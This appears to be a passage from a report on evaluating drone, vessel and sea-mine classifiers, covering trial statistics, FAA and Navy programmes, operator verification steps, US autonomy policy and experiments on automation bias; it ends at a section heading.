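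Mobility Engineering Technology's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace* describes a two-week trial in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested detection equipment on more than 100 home-built and commercial drones. According to the FAA, the equipment detected and identified all of them. If each of 100 drones counts as one independent trial, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The FAA's claim covers several types of equipment together, so one product may have missed drones that another detected. It also doesn't include the number of false alarms.

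### Why a flock is not 300 trials

The rule of three assumes that each trial provides new information. Three hundred gull tracks from 10 flocks provide much less information than 300 tracks of gulls met on separate occasions, because birds in the same flock are similar in size, speed and wingbeat, and fly in the same weather. If the classifier labels one bird in a flock correctly, it will probably label the others correctly too.

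A common rough correction is:

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of tracks in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 30 tracks per flock and a ρ of 0.5, the 300 tracks are equivalent to 300 / 15.5, or about 19 independent trials. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 15% instead of 1%. If ρ were 1, the tracks would be equivalent to only 10 trials, one per flock.

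The same applies to a sonar test on 300 rocks from one boulder field. The rocks share a geology, and the vehicle probably scanned them on the same day with the same settings, so a good result is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform on a coral reef. Testers can estimate ρ from the results if they have enough groups. Without an estimate, a cautious choice is to count flocks, days or patches of seabed instead of individual objects. Ten more rocks from ten other places would usually add more evidence than another hundred from the same field.

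### Government tests at airports

From February 2016 to December 2017, the FAA and other agencies assessed drone detection equipment at airports in Atlantic City, New York, Denver and Dallas-Fort Worth. In a letter to airports, FAA (2018) concluded that the technology was not ready for civil airports. There were more sources of radio interference than it had expected, which made detection harder and sometimes impossible. Drones that hovered or flew autonomously were also hard to detect. The systems needed many staff, partly to work out which alarms were false. The FAA added that equipment quickly became obsolete because drones were changing so fast.

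Both drones and detectors have changed since then, so these findings are now mostly of historical interest. They do explain why later testers put so much effort into studying the site. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) describes a new programme that the FAA began in 2021 at its technical centre in Atlantic City, where it checked that each technology was safe to test elsewhere. The FAA then planned to repeat the measurements at four airports, chosen for their variety, to find out how geography, noise and nearby buildings affected the results.

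Lyons and Patterson (2024), in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*, report that the completed programme tested 30 technologies from 18 vendors, using 42 drones on 14,772 flights. They give a "success rate" of 62% for detection technologies and 33% for mitigation technologies such as jammers. These percentages are the shares of technologies that completed the programme (13 of 21 and 3 of 9), not the shares of drones detected or stopped. Radio problems and poor performance were the main reasons for removing a vendor. According to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*, the FAA was still analysing how well the equipment had performed when one of its officials announced the percentages.

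The nearly 15,000 flights all used the same 42 drones, so they are good evidence about those drones in many positions but much weaker evidence about other models. Even if a detector had found all 42, and the 42 were a random sample of different models, it could still miss up to about 7% of models on the market, according to the rule of three.

The tests also found faults that a buyer would struggle to detect. Some radars used a wider band of frequencies than their vendors had advertised, according to the FAA's *UAS Detection Mitigation Systems ARC Final Report* (2024), written by an advisory committee. At an airport, stray signals can disturb navigation equipment. The committee suggested letting outside companies test simple equipment such as cameras, but having only the FAA test radars.

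The FAA planned to turn the results into minimum standards, not to name a winner. An FAA presentation scheduled the standards for detection equipment for 2025, with more research and testing through 2028. In July 2026, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration worked together on testing at a range near Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, partly to find out how much radio interference an airport can tolerate. Chen's account of this work, *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment*, includes no detection or false-alarm rates. In November, five US departments agreed to coordinate field tests and share data (MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*). The agreement should reduce duplicate testing, but an airport choosing a product will benefit only if it can see the results.

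### When conditions change

A system can pass its test and still get worse after installation because the objects or their surroundings no longer resemble the training data. This difference is called distribution shift. In the examples from earlier sections, Reuter's acoustic detector raised many more false alarms on washing machines and chainsaws than on ordinary background sound, and Hashemi's ship classifiers did worse on ships absent from their training data. Hashemi's result is the clearest example of new objects causing errors, because both tests used the same collection and type of network. Camera detectors also scored very differently from one image collection to another, but the collections differ in location, camera and difficulty, so a new site may not explain the whole difference.

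Sensor settings can have a similar effect. The Bulgarian system that picked up a bird was reportedly set to high sensitivity, and a classifier trained on data from a less sensitive setting would have had few such birds to learn from. A manufacturer's update to the radar software can cause the same problem if it changes how the radar filters echoes.

Seasonal effects are harder to measure. When Hummel and colleagues tested a ship classifier on later recordings, most of the samples came from new ships, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the season from the effect of the new ships. For a drone detector, bird migration is a concern. Suppose a classifier passes its test in July, when the power station's radar forms 10,000 tracks a day and the classifier raises 100 false alarms. In October, geese add 5,000 tracks a day, and the classifier mislabels 4% of them as drones because it was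 trained on summer data. The guard then gets 300 false alarms a day.

The base-rate correction from the threshold section does not solve this, because the geese are new to the classifier, so the developers need recordings of geese.

A buyer can estimate the risk by asking the developers to train the classifier on data from all their sites except one, test it on that one, and repeat this for each site. Suppose the results at four sites are 12, 15, 20 and 95 false alarms a day. The average of about 36 describes none of the sites well. The buyer should find out what caused the false alarms at the worst site and whether the new site has the same problem.

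### Objects the classifier has never encountered

A classifier with only two classes, drone and bird, might score a party balloon as 70% drone and 30% bird. Open-set recognition adds the answer "unknown" for objects that fit none of the known classes.

The simplest method labels an object "unknown" when its highest score is below a limit, such as 80%. This would catch the balloon above, but a classifier can also give an unfamiliar object a very high score. Other methods measure how far the object's features are from those of the training examples, or train the classifier on a broad class of "other" objects. All of these methods are least reliable when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a familiar one.

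When unfamiliar objects are rare, most "unknown" labels can be wrong, just as most threat alarms can be when threats are rare. Suppose that 5 of the site's 10,000 daily tracks come from unfamiliar objects, and that the software labels 80% of these "unknown" but also 3% of the familiar ones. The guard gets about 304 "unknown" tracks a day, of which 4 are unfamiliar. A stricter limit for the "unknown" label would reduce the number of checks, but the software would then give more unfamiliar objects a familiar name.

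An open-set test therefore has to report both error rates, using object types that the developers had no examples of. Ordinary accuracy figures cannot replace this test, because they cover only types that the classifier knows. Still, a model that often confuses familiar types, like the drone classifier in *DroneShield-AI*, is unlikely to recognise unfamiliar objects well.

Radio receivers have this problem whenever a new drone model reaches the market. One vendor, DroneShield, tries to address it with its RfAI-3 software, which creates a signature for each unfamiliar signal. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the software can use that signature as a reference if a similar signal appears later. This is also the vendor's claim, given without error rates.

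The reuse of new signatures needs its own test. If the operator marks a neighbour's new Wi-Fi equipment as a drone, the system could repeat the mistake every day. If the operator wrongly dismisses a drone's signal as harmless, the system may give it a low priority next time. To check the vendor's claim, a tester could bring 20 drones with unlisted signals and 20 other unlisted devices, then count the alerts for each group on the first day and a week later.

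### Decoys and deliberate deception

An adversary may try to fool a classifier by making a harmless object look like a threat, so that the defenders waste time or ammunition on it, or by making a threat look harmless. An adversary can also use unfamiliar equipment. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* notes that modified and home-built drones often use non-standard communication protocols, which makes ordinary radio detection less effective.

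A test can measure how the system responds to the testers' decoys and how long the site's sensors are kept busy when decoys fool it. If a site has one camera and each decoy occupies it for two minutes, 10 decoys would keep it busy for 20 minutes, and a real drone might arrive in that time. This result is useful even if the adversary's decoys look different, because it depends mainly on how many objects the site can check at once.

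A test cannot reliably predict how often future deception will fool a classifier. The rule of three assumes that future objects come from the same mix as those in the test, but an adversary picks whatever he expects to work. A system might make no mistakes in 300 trials and still fail every time against one trick that the testers did not try. That trick would probably work at every other site with the same software.

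Some buyers employ a red team, a group that plays the adversary and looks for weaknesses that the developers can then fix. If the team finds none, how much that result means depends on how long it worked, how much it knew about the system and which methods it tried. The report should record these details, but they should not be published. Combining sensors that measure different things usually makes the system harder to deceive, and the red team should attack the combined system as well as each sensor.

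### Monitoring after installation

The number of alarms per day is easy to monitor but hard to interpret. Cory Siskind, whose company, Base Operations, sells software for analysing drone sightings, says the head of US Northern Command has said that drones intrude on military installations once or twice a day (Vincent, 2026, *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*). According to Siskind, the commander could not say whether the problem was growing or more systems were detecting it.

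Siskind also says that on recent deployments officers were still logging sightings in spreadsheets and turning them into a slide for their commander every day. In one process, an outside agency took two months to analyse the detections, so its report was out of date when it arrived. She has a product to sell, but the problem she describes is serious, because a report in December is too late to help if the false-alarm rate triples in October.

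A useful log contains the score, the sensor settings, the software version and what the object turned out to be. Operators can use it to calculate the share of alarms that were real and check whether the scores are still calibrated. A sudden rise in "unknown" labels is an early sign that something at the site has changed.

Misses don't appear in such a log, because nobody noticed the drone. The site can measure them only by flying its own test drones or placing dummy mines on the seabed. Suppose a site makes 10 test flights a month. If the detection rate falls from 95% to 80%, the chance of two or more misses in a month rises from 9% to 62%. The site would probably notice the change within two months, but with one flight a month it could take a year or more.

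### Project AMMO and the speed of updates

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is meant to speed up this process for underwater mine detection. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* that the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026. Domino's software combines data from side-scan sonar and cameras. The Navy can use it to monitor how its detection models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections.

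Before Domino became involved, teaching an underwater vehicle to recognise a new mine could take up to six months. The company says it has cut this to days. Its chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that if vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic had to find Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy could be ready "in a week rather than a year" with Domino's technology. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The published accounts of the Hormuz clearance do not show whether the project's models helped to find any mines there.

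The claim is plausible for the computing work, since retraining a model and copying it to a vehicle need not take months. Collecting and labelling sonar images of a new mine is slower, particularly if nobody has one to scan, and software for managing models does little to speed it up. In Robinson's example, both the mine and the seabed change, so the classifier would need examples of harmless objects from the strait as well as of Iranian mines.

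To confirm the claim, the Navy would have to publish, or give an independent auditor, the dates of each step for several updates: the first report of the new mine, the first usable images, the end of training, the approval and the installation. An update finished five days after data collection ends may still come five months after the first report. A fast update is useful only if it improves performance, so the auditor would also need detection rates and false alarms per square kilometre before and after each update, measured on a seabed the developers had not used.

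A fast update also needs a check that the classifier still recognises the old mines. Training on new examples changes the internal numbers the classifier uses to recognise old mines, and can make it worse at doing so. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The table shows an invented update tested on 200 images of old mines and 100 of a new one.

| | Before the update | After the update |
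|---|---|---|
| Old mines detected | 180 of 200 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| New mines detected | 40 of 100 (40%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| All mines detected | 220 of 300 (73%) | 255 of 300 (85%) |

The overall rate improves by 12 percentage points, but the classifier now misses 30 old mines instead of 20. The Navy might accept this in a strait where it expects only the new mine, but not in the Baltic. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. They should also run every version on the same fixed set of old images, list the mines that the previous version found and the new one missed, and keep the previous version ready in case they need to revert. They should check the threshold too, since a score of 0.8 from the new version may not mean the same as it did before.

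The FAA's advisory committee recommended less checking than this for counter-drone systems. Under its proposal, an approved product would not need regular retesting, and updating its signature library would not trigger an FAA review. The FAA would rely on usage reports, operators' feedback and methods such as comparison tests. This would let vendors add signatures for new drones quickly. However, a signature that also matches common Wi-Fi equipment could cause false alarms at every site that installs it, and operators' feedback is unlikely to reveal drones that the new version has stopped detecting. A short automatic test on stored recordings of old drones and ordinary radio traffic would catch many such faults without delaying the update much.

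## Checking a suggested label before acting

Even a well-tested classifier raises false alarms, so an operator has to check its labels before anyone jams, shoots or sends a patrol. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Ask what evidence produced the label.
2. Look for a source that can be right when the first one is wrong.
3. Find out whether the object is friendly or part of ordinary traffic.
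4. Watch how it behaves.
5. Act, wait, or pass the decision up.

Behaviour comes late because it takes time to observe, while a list of approved flights may clear a drone in seconds.

### The procedure at the power station

Suppose the power station's screen labels the quadcopter "drone" with a score of 0.93. The operator first opens the details. If the radar has detected rotor lines, the label is fairly strong evidence. If the label is based on five seconds of smooth flight, a gliding gull could have produced it. He also checks how many sensors contributed, because two reports on the map may come from the same radar, one directly and one relayed by a neighbouring site.

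Next he looks for a source with different weaknesses. If a radio receiver picks up a drone's control signal from the same direction, that is good independent evidence. The camera is only partly independent, because the radar usually points it. If the radar points it at the wrong patch of sky, a clear picture of a gull doesn't show that the object on radar is a gull. Zooming out to look for a second object takes a few seconds and can catch this mistake.

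Third, the operator compares the track with approved flights and Remote ID signals, and asks the police whether the drone is theirs. If none of this explains the drone, the operator watches for the signs of intent listed in the first section.

The operator can then act, wait or pass the decision up. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to arrive while a response can still work. If somebody else has the authority to respond, that person needs the facts and the deadline. A useful message would be: "Quadcopter, confirmed on camera, no Remote ID, not on the flight list, 1.8 kilometres away, decision needed in 35 seconds."

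The table gives the equivalent checks in each setting.

| Step | In the air | On the surface | On the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Rotor lines, flight path, radio signature | Missing AIS match, unusual track | Bright echo, shadow, change since an earlier survey |
| Independent source | Camera, radio receiver | Camera, patrol boat or aircraft | Second angle, closer sensor |
| Friend or ordinary traffic | IFF, Remote ID, flight plans | AIS, port schedule, hailing | Charts of wrecks and cables, records of exercise mines |
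| Behaviour | Route, hovering, reaction to a warning | Reaction to a hail, change of course | None |
| Response | Find the pilot, jam or shoot | Send a patrol, board | Mark and avoid, send a diver, destroy |

### The time budget

Suppose a drone approaches at 20 metres a second. The radar first detects it 3 kilometres away, and the defenders must stop it before it comes within 500 metres. It covers those 2,500 metres in 125 seconds. If starting a track takes 10 seconds, pointing and focusing the camera takes 20, and the countermeasure takes 30, the defenders have 65 seconds left for judgement.

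| Speed | Time from 3 km to 500 m | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 250 seconds | 190 seconds |
| 20 m/s | 125 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 30 m/s | 83 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 40 m/s | 62.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 50 m/s | 50 seconds | 10 seconds short |

If the drone flies at 50 metres a second, time runs out before the operator has considered the label. The radar would have to detect the drone at 6.75 kilometres to restore the 65 seconds. Speed alone doesn't prove that the object is hostile, since many light aircraft fly at about 50 metres a second.

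The countermeasure takes 30 seconds, so if the drone flies at 20 metres a second, somebody has to order it before the drone comes within 1,100 metres. This limits how much the operator can gain by waiting for a better picture. In the zoomed-in camera from the section on drones, a DJI Mini 2 would span about 4 pixels at 3 kilometres and 10 or 11 at 1,100 metres, which may still be too few to tell it from a bird.

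Small delays quickly use up the available time. In the DHS test, the radar took a median of 31 seconds to locate a drone with a clear line of sight. If that delay starts when the drone is 3 kilometres away, only 34 seconds remain for judgement, and there is no longer time for a 40-second phone call to a superior.

The site can save time by loading the day's approved flights into the software beforehand and agreeing in advance who decides when the usual person is away. The software can query IFF and Remote ID while the camera is still turning. A longer-range radar helps most against slow drones, because an extra kilometre of range adds 50 seconds for a drone flying at 20 metres a second but only 20 seconds for one flying at 50 metres a second. Shortening the countermeasure from 30 seconds to 10 saves 20 seconds at any speed.

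### IFF, Remote ID and flight plans

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar or ground station sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns a coded answer. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is harder to interpret, because the aircraft may be hostile, or its transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with an old code. A civilian airliner cannot answer the encrypted military query, although it normally answers the civil one.

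How strongly a missing IFF reply suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft nearby. Suppose 100 military aircraft approach a base over several weeks, 90 friendly and 10 hostile, and IFF works on 95% of the friendly ones. On average, 4.5 friendly aircraft and all 10 hostile ones fail to reply, so 31% of the aircraft that don't reply are friendly. In 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American fighter, a case examined in a later section.

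Small drones often carry no IFF, because a transponder adds weight and cost and a captured one might reveal secret codes. If the 100 aircraft in the example were small drones without transponders, none would answer the query, so it would not help tell friend from enemy. 90% of the silent drones would be friendly, and an operator who treated silence as hostile would shoot down nine friendly drones for every enemy one.

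For civilian drones, the operator can compare the position broadcast by Remote ID with the radar track. If the two are 800 metres apart, there may be a second drone or a false broadcast. A missing signal is weak evidence of a threat, because recreational drones under 250 grams do not have to broadcast Remote ID in the United States, and home-built drones may lack the equipment. A guard can use a matching signal to find the pilot, but it doesn't establish what the pilot intends.

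Flight plans have similar limits. Only 2 of the 125 drone flights that Norwegian police detected around Oslo's airport had approval, so unlisted flights are common there. An approved flight may also run late or drift outside its area. The operator should match each listed flight to one track, because approval for one survey drone does not cover a second drone over the same roof.

### Friendly drones in Ukraine

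Ukrainian troops can't always tell whose drone is approaching their positions. According to ITnews, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Business Insider report, they often open fire if a suspicious drone flies straight at them. A representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics said they do this when the drone is less than 100 metres away.

A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres in five seconds, which is too little time for the five steps. The reasoning in the threshold section still supports the rule. A friendly drone can be replaced, but a missed attack drone may kill several soldiers, so even a modest probability of attack justifies firing. The rule would be far harder to defend if the object could have people on board.

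Ukraine uses a system called Delta to track its own drones and lose fewer of them to its own troops. It can help only if the troops in the trench can see the tracks and the tracks are current. A friendly drone that has lost its data link could be missing from the map or shown in the wrong place. ITnews does not report how many drones Ukraine loses this way or how far Delta has reduced the number.

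### Hailing, patrol and boarding

A coast guard can radio a ship to ask what its crew are doing, addressing it by its AIS name or, if there is none, by its position and course. Some answers are easy to check, such as when the crew say they are waiting for a berth and the port can confirm it. But a crew with something to hide can give a believable answer, and an innocent crew may not reply because nobody is listening to that channel or understands the language.

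A patrol can look for details that radar and AIS cannot provide, such as the name on the hull, fishing nets in use or a missing anchor. A patrol boat travelling at 30 knots takes 20 minutes to cover 10 nautical miles, and longer to reach a ship that is moving away. Boarding provides the best evidence, because officers can inspect the papers and cargo and question the crew, but it is also the most intrusive check. To board a foreign ship on the high seas, a warship generally needs the consent of the country where the ship is registered, or one of a few other legal grounds, such as suspected piracy.

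A small boat heading for a warship leaves much less time to check a label. At 15 metres a second, it goes from 3,000 metres away to 500 in 167 seconds. The warship's crew can use the radio, a loudspeaker, lights and a horn, and watch how the boat reacts. A boat that turns away is probably harmless, but one that keeps coming may be attacking, or the people aboard may not hear the warning over the engine.

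### A closer look at a mine-like contact

On the seabed, the operator has to rely mostly on better images to check a label. The operator first checks whether the label depends on a clear shadow or only on a bright spot, then looks at charts of wrecks, cables and earlier contacts. If a prewar survey shows the same object in the same place, the object is probably not a newly laid mine, though it could be an old one.

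The operator next makes a second sonar pass and sends a vehicle for a closer look. If the vehicle finds only bare sand, the operator should compare nearby rocks or ripples in the two images before concluding that nothing is there. In murky water, a camera may produce no usable picture even at the right spot. A diver can then inspect the object directly, but has to approach something that may explode.

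A team may also destroy a contact without identifying it, if this is quicker and no cable or pipeline is nearby. This makes the spot safer, but nobody learns whether the label was correct. The team also loses an example that could have helped retrain the classifier, and the explosion may leave debris that produces new contacts in the next survey.

### What the screen invites the operator to do

How the software presents its suggestion affects which of these checks an operator is likely to make.

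| Display | Example | What it invites | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "Drone, 0.93" | Comparing the number with a threshold | Reading 0.93 as the chance of an attack |
| Evidence | "Drone: rotor lines, steady speed" | Checking the evidence with another sensor | Reading takes time, and a neat explanation can make a weak label persuasive |
| Alternatives | "Drone 55%, bird 45%" | Looking for a feature that separates the two | The correct answer may not be on the list |
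| "Unknown" | "Unknown flying object" | Gathering more information | The operator leaves the object unresolved |

A score is quick to read and useful for deciding which of 20 tracks to examine first. For a single track close to the deadline, evidence and alternatives are more useful because they suggest what to check. If the choice is between a drone and a bird, the operator can look for flapping wings.

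*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on autonomous ships, which operators often supervise from shore. It recommends that software present its decision, its reasons and the alternative actions, so that operators know what the system is doing. Because too much information overloads people, it also proposes a display that adjusts its explanations to the operator's mental state and workload. A simpler version for counter-drone work would show one line of evidence, with the rest available in one click.

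An "unknown" label needs an instruction about what to do next. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, asked 35 people, mostly students, to classify simulated vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect. Each vessel had seven features, such as whether its AIS was on. Up to two warning signs meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. Participants had no AI assistance and had to remember the rule while the features changed.

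In the three main scenarios, participants correctly labelled 96% to 97% of friendly vessels but only 60% to 75% of suspect ones. They put most of the missed suspects in the "uncertain" group. When they labelled a vessel "suspect", they were right at least 93% of the time. The experiment tested counting and memory more than judgement, so trained operators might do better. The result still suggests a danger for real systems, since an operator can label a threatening vessel "uncertain" and move on. The software could prevent this by attaching a deadline and a next step to each "unknown" label, such as "camera check within 20 seconds".

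A Department of Defense directive requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The controls must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive doesn't require scores, alternatives or "unknown" labels, so a buyer has to specify them.

### What the rules require of human judgement

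US Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The policy does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander who switches on a base's defences for one night, within a set area, may therefore have exercised the required judgement before the first drone appears.

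The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, this was deliberate, and US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the situation, including the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon may fail. This flexibility suits a rule covering both a five-second missile defence and a planned strike, but it makes violations hard to prove.

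The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else to stop or request further input. It exempts the supervised defences described in the first section from senior review, along with autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

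Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an earlier article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the 2012 version. The 2023 version also permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human input.

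These rules may change soon. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, so a unit should check that it is using the current text. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would put more detailed rules into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target, which would help investigators after a mistake. Congress had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

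Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum speeds up the approval of equipment. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that he reissued it in November as a "corrected copy". According to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and the armed services should not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A retrained classifier should count as a material change until tests show otherwise.

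The law of armed conflict also applies, alongside national policy. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks directed at civilians or civilian objects, and its rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. For operations at sea and in the air, it requires all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian losses. What is feasible depends partly on time, so a crew with ten minutes should make checks that a crew with ten seconds cannot. The protocol dates from 1977 and does not mention autonomous weapons. In peacetime, the guard at the power station works under domestic law, which usually gives him much less freedom to use force.

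Other governments use different wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, lists "appropriate human oversight" for the United Kingdom and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. In September 2025, 42 countries called for "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons. None of these phrases specifies how long an operator must spend checking a label.

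### Automatic response at short range

The main argument for automatic response is that people are too slow. At 50 metres a second, the time budget above leaves the operator no time. A group of drones creates the same problem at lower speeds. If ten arrive together at 20 metres a second, the operator has 65 seconds to judge them all, or 6.5 seconds each.

The US military has moved towards this view. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service cites, the US government argued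 that automated targeting could be more accurate and cause less harm to civilians.

Critics want a person to remain responsible for each decision to use lethal force. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that removing people from these decisions makes it easier to kill, and therefore to go to war. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democrat, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because they doubt these weapons can comply with the law of war.

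Most of these objections concern weapons that kill people, and they apply less directly to a gun that shoots at uncrewed drones. They become more relevant if the gun mistakes a helicopter for a drone or the wreckage falls on a street. "Meaningful human control" can also mean control over where and when a weapon operates, so a government that supports the principle may still accept automatic defence inside a closed area.

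Supporters of human confirmation can answer the speed argument by proposing earlier detection or by proposing that operators approve several targets at once. US policy already allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security warns that the limits of such a group are unclear, particularly if its members scatter. If an operator approves eight drones approaching from the north and a ninth object appears 20 seconds later, the approval should not cover it, since it may be a rescue helicopter.

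Supporters of automation can answer that a confirmation given in six seconds is often a formality. The operator may have only the label and score that the machine would have acted on, and automation bias, which a later section examines, may lead him to accept a wrong label. This is a good argument against making a confirm button the only safeguard, but it doesn't apply when the operator has information that the software lacks, such as a phone call from the police about a police drone.

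Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, takes a position between the two sides. He told NOTUS that he worries less about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to establish in law that people decide whether to use force.

How often the alarms are wrong matters as much as how fast the drones are. At the quiet site in the threshold section, the classifier raised about 100 false alarms a day, so an automatic jammer would target about 100 harmless objects a day. On the ship under attack, 83% of alarms were correct, so about one automatic shot in six would be aimed at something harmless. A captain may accept that if the airspace is closed, no friendly aircraft are near, and the worst likely result is a wasted missile. The same error rate would be indefensible near a working airport,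 even against drones flying at 50 metres a second. The airport has to make time to check alarms, through earlier detection or a faster countermeasure, or accept that some drones will get through.

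## How well operators check in experiments

A human check is worth the time it takes only if the operator catches more of the software's mistakes than he introduces. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly with students or members of the public rather than working operators.

### Following wrong alarms and ignoring right ones

Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion when the other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a guard might see a gull on camera but report a drone because the system has labelled it one. He can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alarm, perhaps because most earlier alarms were false (the cry-wolf effect) or because he distrusts advice from machines (algorithm aversion). Experimenters can test for algorithm aversion by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people it came from software and others that it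 came from a human.

Suppose software labels 100 tracks, of which 20 are threats. It raises an alarm for 18 of the threats and 8 of the harmless objects. An operator checks only these 26 alarms, not the other 74 tracks. He rejects 6 of the 8 false alarms, but also 9 of the 18 correct ones.

| | Software alone | Software plus operator |
|---|---|---|
| Threats reported | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
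| Correct labels | 90 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

The operator followed 25% of the false alarms and ignored 50% of the correct ones. Overall accuracy fell by only three percentage points, but the number of missed threats rose from 2 to 11. Because the operator's checks prevented 6 false alarms and added 9 misses, they were worthwhile only if a miss does less than two-thirds as much harm as a false alarm, which is rarely true in defence.

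A team did worse than its aid in a real experiment too. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with experience of AI judged 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 of the alerts, or 70%. People who saw its verdicts without explanations were right 62% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict.

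In many experiments, participants give a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether a participant followed wrong advice or would have made the same mistake alone.

### The experiments closest to real work

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army drone operators, who averaged 878 flight hours, in the Army's own simulator. Each spent 60 minutes searching a busy area for an important target while an aid reported the positions of armoured vehicles. The operator had to confirm or deny each report before it disappeared from the screen. For half the operators, 90% of the reports were correct, and for the other half, 70% were.

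The groups did not differ on two standard trust questionnaires. The group with the more accurate aid scored higher on a single question about whether they believed the system over themselves when unsure. All the operators came to the laboratory after a long working day, and the difference in trust was largest among those who felt most tired. However, dividing the 22 operators by two levels of accuracy and three of fatigue gives groups that average fewer than four people. The results also measure trust rather than the number of false alerts that operators confirmed, so they don't show how well the operators checked.

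An experiment on sonar mine detection used a realistic task, but its participants were 50 psychology students. Each looked at 340 images of the seabed and marked any mine they saw. They then received advice from a recognition program and from a supposed human teammate, whose answers the researchers had programmed. The students worked at their own pace, though a suggested time limit allowed about eight seconds per image.

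The program was wrong about 31% of the images for both groups of students. For one group, it raised false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 5.6%. For the other, it raised false alarms on 5.6% and missed mines on 25%. Trust in the program fell during the session, with no measurable difference between the groups. The students whose program raised few false alarms became more confident in themselves and trusted their teammate more than the other group did. They may have spotted mines that the program missed and credited themselves and the teammate. These results don't show which setting helped students find more mines.

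The 2026 maritime study by Schulze and colleagues, described in the previous section, has not yet tested an aid. Participants had 12 minutes to classify 30 vessels, whose features changed twice. Checking every vessel at the start and again after each change allowed eight seconds per check. Participants classified 81% correctly. A sheet showing the classification rule, which they had only during training, made no measurable difference to accuracy. They correctly answered only 57% to 67% of true-or-false questions about the scenarios, where guessing would give 50%, and tended to be overconfident in their answers.

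The researchers plan to add Cognitive Shadow, software that learns to imitate people's decisions and then advises them, in later phases. If it is trained on the participants' answers, it could learn their habit of labelling suspect vessels "uncertain", and would then help least with the vessels that people already miss.

### How often people follow wrong advice

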